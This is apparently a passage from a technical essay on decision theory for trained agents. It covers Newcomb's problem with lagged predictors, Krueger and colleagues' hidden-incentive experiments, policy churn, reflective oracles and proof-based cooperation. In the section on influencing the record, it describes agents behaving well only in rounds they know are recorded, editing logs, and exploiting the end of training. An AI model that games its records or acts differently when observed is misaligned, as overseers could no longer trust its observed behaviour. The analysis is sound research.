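| 0.95 | 134 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 687 | 109 |

If each round is a separate episode, standard training corresponds to *g* = 0. The discount factor in a reinforcement learning algorithm applies only to later steps of the same episode, so the algorithm never credits an action for filling a box 100 updates later. The table therefore describes the incentive for an agent that plans across rounds.

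These limits assume that every forecast has the same age. A predictor that uses a running average of past behaviour gives a much stronger incentive. Suppose the latest update counts for 1% of the forecast and the weight of older ones fades by 1% per update. The average age of the record is again 100 updates, but some of the benefit comes at once. If *M* is the average age, one-boxing is worth

$1,000,000 × *g* / (*M*(1 − *g*) + *g*),

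or $159,664 at *g* = 0.95 and *M* = 100. One-boxing pays until the average age reaches almost 19,000 updates, compared with 134 for a fixed lag.

### Reputation or prediction

An agent that one-boxes for this reason is building a reputation. Its action causes later boxes to be full, just as paying a bill on time makes later credit easier to get, so evidential and causal decision theory both count the benefit. Neal excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem by requiring that participants have no motive to influence later predictions, which probably means that nobody can take part twice.

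*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) argues that one should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it occurs once. It also argues that Nozick's description leaves open which case is meant, and it treats confusion between the two as a source of the whole dispute. But this doesn't explain why some people would take one box even if they knew there was only one round.

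Announcing that the log will be deleted after the current round could separate the two motives. An agent that cares only about its reputation would then take both boxes, while an agent that takes one box because it expects the forecast to match its choice would have no reason to change.

The end of training has the same effect as deleting the log. In a run of 10,000 updates with a lag of 100, nothing the agent does in the last 100 updates affects a later box. An agent that plans ahead can two-box throughout that period and still find every box full. One-boxing before then keeps its full value, because the box at update 9,900 depends only on what the agent did at update 9,800. The incentive to two-box therefore doesn't spread back to earlier updates, unlike with a fixed counter.

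The argument changes if the predictor stores a snapshot of the agent's weights, because a single action affects the snapshot only if training on that action changes the weights. The predictor then runs the old weights again to decide what to put in the later box. An agent with those weights can't be sure that it isn't that run, so Neal's argument for one-boxing applies again, though the money goes to a successor that training has altered. If the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, it should one-box as long as it values the successor's money at more than a thousandth of its own. The threshold was the same for the log, but in that case the agent knew that its choice was real.

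An evidential decision theorist may also one-box even if it ignores the future. If training has changed the policy little over the last *L* updates, one-boxing now is evidence that the policy one-boxed *L* updates ago. This reason no longer applies once the agent has read the log, because it then already knows what the earlier policy did.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether training can make a system respond to an incentive of this kind when the designer intends it not to. The paper concerns systems that improve their scores by changing their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. An incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

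Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player's move is the learner's own previous move, a cached rollout with a lag of one step. The learner gets these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but a learner that considers only the present reward should defect. Krueger and colleagues counted defection as a pass because it shows the learner isn't sacrificing present reward to change its future situation.

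The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and the learner did not observe its previous move. It was trained using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so its actions got no credit for later rewards. This learner almost always passed the test. The basic learner also almost always passed a second test, in which it had to predict two random quantities with an average of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it removed the noise from the other at the next step.

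Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every *T* steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then slightly alters every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. With large populations and small *T*, cooperation often became common, although the rewards and the discount factor were the same as before.

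Part of the reason is that selection works over a longer period than the learner does. A learner that cooperates throughout an interval tends to have a higher score at its end than one that defects throughout. But cooperation also survived at *T* = 1, where this explanation fails. Krueger and colleagues trace how with five learners that all cooperate and score 0:

1. One learner switches to defecting. Its previous move was to cooperate, so it scores 0.5, and selection copies it over a second learner.
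2. The second learner now defects too, and it scores 0.5 because its own previous move was to cooperate. The first now faces its own defection and scores −0.5.
3. Selection replaces the first learner, now the worst, with a copy of the second. Both defect, and the cycle repeats.

The other three learners never get replaced, so defection doesn't spread. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and has a good score as a result, and selection reflects this correlation.

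Two further experiments separated these explanations. The first used REINFORCE instead of population-based training as the outer process, and cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period were the cause. To isolate the correlation, the second used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, random actions 10% of the time, and no outer process. The learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. In those runs, its value estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. It cooperated only when the researchers gave it one artificial memory of mutual defection and set its previous move to cooperation; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

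Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The reward for cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so selection no longer favours the one that cooperated. Cooperation fell nearly to its level without population-based training, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and *T* = 1, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

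Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a small network recommended news articles to ten types of user, whose interests and loyalty shifted with what it showed them. Population-based training with 20 learners raised the network's accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests more. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the user populations grow apart, so different behaviour works best for the population a learner is moved to.

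A pass on this test is undesirable for someone who wants one-boxing, and context swapping would remove the one effect that favours one-boxing. The tests are also very small by current standards. They do show that processes outside the learning algorithm can influence the direction of training. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the best is doing by hand what population-based training automates.

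*MONA* (2025) deliberately uses a short horizon: training doesn't credit an action with later rewards, so the agent doesn't learn multi-step plans for cheating its reward. To keep the agent useful, the reward includes an overseer's approval, which can take distant consequences into account. With a lagged predictor, leaving out later rewards would remove any training incentive to build a reputation. But an overseer who valued full boxes could give one-boxing a bonus of more than $1,000, and the policy would then learn to one-box without itself working towards later boxes.

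### How fast the record goes out of date

In the drifting-policy example, the forecast is least accurate at update 100. The record then shows 99% one-boxing, but the policy always takes both boxes, so the forecast is right 1% of the time. The policy also earns the most at this point. Aryal and colleagues could give their predictor a fixed accuracy because it read the current policy, but the accuracy of a forecast from stored behaviour depends on how fast the policy is changing.

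Neural networks can change faster than their developers expect. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the action that a network rates highest, using DQN-style agents playing Atari games. These agents already keep a frozen snapshot of their network for training. When the snapshot is one update old, comparing its highest-rated actions with the current network's gives the error of a predictor with *L* = 1.

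In a typical run, the preferred action changed in about 10% of situations after one update. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations. Most of this change therefore does not improve the policy. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in a network's value estimates and in its policy amplify each other.

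Suppose each update reversed a choice between one-boxing and two-boxing with probability 0.1, independently of earlier updates. A record would match the current choice with probability (1 + 0.8<sup>L</sup>)/2:

| Age of the record in updates | Chance that it matches the current choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 50.06% |

After 31 updates, the match would fall below 50.05%, the accuracy below which evidential decision theory stops recommending one-boxing. Real changes are probably not independent, since some choices may flip often and others hardly ever. Schaul and colleagues found fewer changes where the network saw a larger difference in value between its best two actions. In Newcomb's problem that difference is only $1,000, while rewards can reach $1,001,000, so the choice might flip more often than most.

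Some error would remain even with slow learning. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) argues that any prediction made without running the agent has some chance of failure. Demski thinks this breaks the loop between an agent and an early predictor, because the agent's actual decision always adds a little information that the predictor lacked.

### Influencing the record and refreshing it

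An agent that cares about later boxes has a reason to influence what goes into the log. If the environment records one round in 100 and the agent can tell which, it can one-box in those rounds and two-box in the rest. Every box is then full, and the agent averages $1,000,990 per round, slightly more than an agent that always one-boxes. An agent that can edit the log doesn't need to one-box in any round.

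How the predictor uses the log also matters. A predictor that always predicts the most common action fills every box if the agent one-boxed in more than half of the recorded rounds, so an agent that one-boxes 51% of the time averages $1,000,490. But a single choice almost never changes which action is most common, so an agent that considers only its next action gains nothing by one-boxing. Drawing entries from the log at random avoids both problems, because each entry then has the same effect on later boxes.

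A designer can make the log harder for the agent to influence by recording at random, keeping the log out of the agent's reach and giving no sign of when recording is on. An agent that can't tell which rounds are recorded does best to one-box in all of them if it values later reward enough. But Demski points out that in any repeated game, a player's moves are partly an attempt to score and partly an attempt to teach the other player how to respond, and it is hard to say how a rational player should combine the two. Logged moves also mix these aims, so a predictor can't treat the log as a plain record of what the agent would do if it weren't being recorded.

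Refreshing the record more often makes the forecasts more accurate. It also shortens the period in which a policy can two-box and still find full boxes, and gives an agent that plans ahead more reason to one-box. At *g* = 0.95, cutting the lag from 200 updates to 1 turns a loss of $965 from one-boxing into a gain of $949,000. Kosoy's learning predictor has a lag of one update, and even an impatient agent facing it usually has reason to one-box.

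Refreshing the stored behaviour more often does not change the direction of standard training. At any lag of one update or more, the forecast is fixed before the current policy acts, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so training would still lead to empty boxes, only sooner. If the designer cuts the lag to zero, the current policy produces the forecast, and crediting the copy's action works again. But the predictor then has to run the current policy, which can bring back the regress.

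## Solving for a consistent prediction instead of simulating

A predictor can also treat its forecast as the unknown in an equation and solve for one that comes true once the agent has responded to it. The forecast then reflects the agent's current policy, and because the predictor doesn't run the agent, no simulation starts another. But the equation may have several solutions, or none.

For two naive FairBots, the equation is *p* = *p*, as before. Every probability of cooperation is consistent, and each player's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 3.

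In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor announces "one-boxing" with probability *p* and "two-boxing" otherwise, and fills the box to match. The agent one-boxes with probability *a* after the first announcement and *b* after the second. The predictor has the right probability if

*p* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

| One-boxes if told "one-boxing" (*a*) | One-boxes if told "two-boxing" (*b*) | Consistent *p* | Average payoff |
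|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | any | $1,000 to $1,000,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | $500,500 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | $500,500 |

The predictor can choose between consistent predictions only for the agent in the first row, which always does as forecast. If that agent disobeys one announcement in a hundred, its payoff can be $1,000 or $1,000,000, depending on which announcement it disobeys. The last row is the contrary agent, for which *p* = 1 − *p*, so the predictor's probability is 1/2. That probability is correct even though the agent falsifies every announcement.

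These equations have solutions because the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with *p*. An agent that could read *p* directly might one-box if *p* is below 1/2 and two-box otherwise. Its actual probability of one-boxing would then be 1 when *p* is below 1/2 and 0 when *p* is 1/2 or more, so no forecast would be correct.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a fraction *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

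- If the probability is above *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether it one-boxes with probability above 1/2, then two-boxes if the answer is yes and one-boxes if it is no. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, the agent would one-box less than half the time, and the second rule would require the answer no. If the oracle said yes less than half the time, the first rule would require yes. So the oracle must say yes exactly half the time. The agent then one-boxes exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the third rule lets the oracle answer at random.

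Fallenstein and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Their proof can be outlined using tables that list the chance of a "yes" for every possible question. Each table determines how programs behave, and that behaviour determines which tables the three rules allow. A reflective oracle is a table that is among those allowed by the behaviour it produces. The theorem guarantees that one exists if, among other conditions, any mixture of two allowed tables is also allowed. This condition holds because answers can be random, so on a borderline question the rules allow any chance of a "yes" from 0 to 1.

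With this oracle, a planner can make a single query instead of running its environment once for each action. The query is about a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the first action's advantage over the second, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. If the oracle reports that this probability is above 1/2, the planner takes the first action. A predictor can safely run this planner because the planner only makes this query and returns the answer.

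This ends the regress but doesn't change the planner's choice. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gains $1,000 out of a possible $1,001,000, so *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.5005 and the planner takes both boxes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 out of 4, so the probability is 0.625 and two planners get 1 each. Fallenstein and colleagues designed these agents to follow causal decision theory. They proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle leads the agents to play it.

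### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor, one of the oracle's inventors, described NicerBot, the oracle version of the epsilon-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. It can do this by drawing a random number *r* between 0 and 1, asking the oracle whether the opponent cooperates with probability above *r*, and cooperating if the answer is yes.

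Against its own copy or a constant defector, NicerBot plays exactly as the grounded FairBot does, but with less computation. If ε is one in a million, a chain of simulations between two grounded FairBots has 999,999 nested calls on average, while NicerBot still makes one query. Because NicerBot has no chain to stop, it needs ε only to rule out every solution of *p* = *p* except full cooperation.

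A causal planner with an oracle would still defect against NicerBot because it treats NicerBot's probability of cooperating as fixed. The planner's average payoff would be 1.15 at ε = 0.05. The post *reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with an oracle can do better than a Nash equilibrium. They can do so against NicerBot if they compare whole policies, because always cooperating earns 3.

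### Agents that have to learn about each other

So far the agents have known exactly which programs they face. An agent that doesn't know can start with a list of policies the other player might be using, give each some probability, and update the probabilities as it plays. It will learn to predict the other player if the true policy is on its list. But the other player is also choosing a best response to its own beliefs, and that best response may be too complicated to be on either player's list. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*.

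A small list of candidate policies can work if it includes the best response to any beliefs about which of them the other player uses. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma considers only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best response to such beliefs is another policy of this kind. If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the best response may no longer be on it.

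In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that the set of policies computable with a reflective oracle includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about policies in the set. They also showed that in any computable game, some policies in the set are each optimal given the others.

Learning can still fail if the agents don't know the rules of the game. An agent may start out convinced that any change in its habits will bring zero reward forever, so it never tries one and never finds out otherwise. In one example, two such agents play matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. One agent always shows the same side, and the other repeats a fixed pattern of three. They win 1/3 and 2/3 of the rounds, though either could win every round by changing its play. *Thompson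 sampling* avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, their play comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers. The program lists all possible questions. At stage *k*, it gives the first *k* questions provisional answers that are multiples of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and tests them by running the programs the questions are about for *k* steps. If it can't extend the answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually settles, but the program can never determine whether this has happened. The method is also far too slow to use.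 The first ten questions have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers, though the search need not visit them all.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, gave a corrected proof for repeated games whose rules the players know. They find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for an agent predicting itself. The assumption matters whenever a game has several equilibria, because players who consult different oracles may expect different equilibria.

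### Agents that predict a world containing themselves

The agents in these proofs learn about the world from what they observe, but not from their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from both. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent acts, it assigns more probability to universes in which it takes that action, and this can change what it expects other agents to do. It chooses the action after which it expects the most reward, as evidential decision theory recommends.

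Two such agents would each have to predict a universe that contains the other's predictions. To prevent a regress, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, an idealised predictor whose hypotheses include universes where agents use that same predictor, and prove that one exists. They also describe an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and uses its model of itself to predict what it will do after that, so it need not simulate its own later planning.

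If an agent's initial beliefs give the actual universe some probability, its predictions converge to the truth. In repeated games, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, an agent may believe that if it acted differently, the others would too.

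This allows copies to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with probability α that the other follows the same policy as itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a list. Let *s* be its current probability that the other is a copy. Cooperating makes the other's cooperation more likely by *s*, which is worth 3*s*, and costs 1. The agent therefore cooperates once *s* is above 1/3. (The paper's own payoffs put the threshold at 1/2.)

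Suppose α is 10%, and half of the policies on the list that fit the play so far would also match the next move. Every round in which both agents act alike is then evidence that they are copies:

| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 31% | defect |
| 4 | 47% | cooperate |
| 5 | 64% | cooperate |

The agents always cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever, which is an equilibrium of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because describing a universe with two copies of the same agent takes about half as much text as describing one with two different agents.

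The case for cooperation is weaker in a single round, because an agent that is certain to cooperate has no evidence about what would happen if it defected. The paper fills this gap by giving mutual defection a tiny probability that shrinks to zero and giving unequal outcomes no probability at all. Even in the limit, the agent believes that its copy would defect if it did, so it cooperates. The result depends on this untested belief. If the tiny probability went instead to the agent defecting while its copy cooperates, the agent would expect to get 4 by defecting, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

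### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A FairBot can also reason about its opponent's code. The proof-based FairBot searches for a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Here P is "both copies cooperate". The axioms prove that if P is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both copies cooperate.

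1. Suppose P is provable. Then each copy's search finds a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each copy therefore cooperates, as its code requires, and P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Each player gets 3. If the axioms prove only true statements, a program that defects against the proof-based FairBot gets at most 1, because there is no proof that it cooperates.

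The proof-based FairBots cooperate because cooperation is the action that requires a proof. Suppose a program instead defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program defect, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The same four steps show this if P is "both copies defect". Both kinds of proof-based program end up taking the opposite of their default action, unlike programs that simulate each other.

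An unlimited proof search might never end. As Oesterheld recounts, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the program still cooperates with its copy if it considers only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters.

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the proof-based FairBot and the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let P now be "the grounded program cooperates". If P is provable, the proof-based program finds the proof and cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too, either because of its coin or because it copies what it simulates. So it is provable that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The proof only has to consider the two results of the coin toss, so it needs no difficult reasoning about probability. A naive FairBot, which has no coin, would also cooperate with the proof-based program,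 because the proof-based program searches for proofs and never runs its opponent.

These proofs are short because the only fact they use about the proof-based program is what it does when it finds a proof. Anyone can read this in a line of the program's code, but a trained network has no such line. The general way to prove what a network will output is to follow its arithmetic, which takes at least as much work as running the network. For a network that uses a trillion weights, that means about two trillion operations for each word or part of a word. If the network also searches for proofs about its opponent, the proof must include that whole search, and two players who rely on such proofs can't both finish. A programmer could avoid this by having a short proof-searching program make the final choice and using the network only to suggest proofs. The other player would then need a proof only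 about the short program.

### Who chooses among the consistent forecasts

If an agent does whatever the predictor forecasts, the predictor's rule for choosing a forecast determines the agent's payoff. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that picks the consistent forecast with the most one-boxing gives this agent $1,000,000, while one that picks the forecast with the least gives it $1,000. If the predictor's owner has to supply the money, always forecasting two-boxing saves the owner $999,000 a round. Checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal that it is steering the agent, because every forecast comes true.

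A predictor can steer an agent even if nobody intends it to. Suppose developers train it to minimise the squared error of its forecasts. If the agent one-boxes with the probability *p* that the predictor states, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 1/2 and zero at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. Training therefore favours forecasts that make the agent predictable, but it doesn't favour one-boxing over two-boxing. Which of the two it forecasts may depend on chance or on the predictor's starting point.

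In games between agents, the choice can also favour one player. Suppose two players get nothing unless they choose the same plan. The first plan gives them 3 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 3. There are three equilibria:

| Forecast | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first plan | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose the second plan | 1 | 3 |
| Each picks its own favourite three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

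Fallenstein and colleagues proved that each of these equilibria is produced by some reflective oracle. Neither player gains by being the only one to depart from the forecast, so whoever selects the oracle decides which player gets more, or whether both do badly.

An agent that understands the set-up can protect itself by leaving only one consistent forecast. In Newcomb's problem, it could always one-box when told "one-boxing" and one-box 1% of the time when told "two-boxing". The only consistent forecast is then one-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000,000. It loses no money by sometimes defying a two-boxing forecast, because the predictor never makes one. In practice, the agent should defy two-boxing forecasts more often, since it may also make mistakes when told "one-boxing". If it one-boxes 99% of the time when told "one-boxing", defying two-boxing forecasts 1% of the time gives it a full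 box in only half of all rounds, while always defying them gives it one in 99%.

Training can make a policy one-box more or less often, depending on the method. A policy might one-box 99% of the time after one forecast and 1% after the other. Raising either figure by 0.1 percentage points raises the average payoff by about $25,000, so a method that compares whole policies favours more one-boxing. Standard training, which credits only the real action, lowers both figures until two-boxing is the only consistent forecast and the policy earns $1,000 a round.
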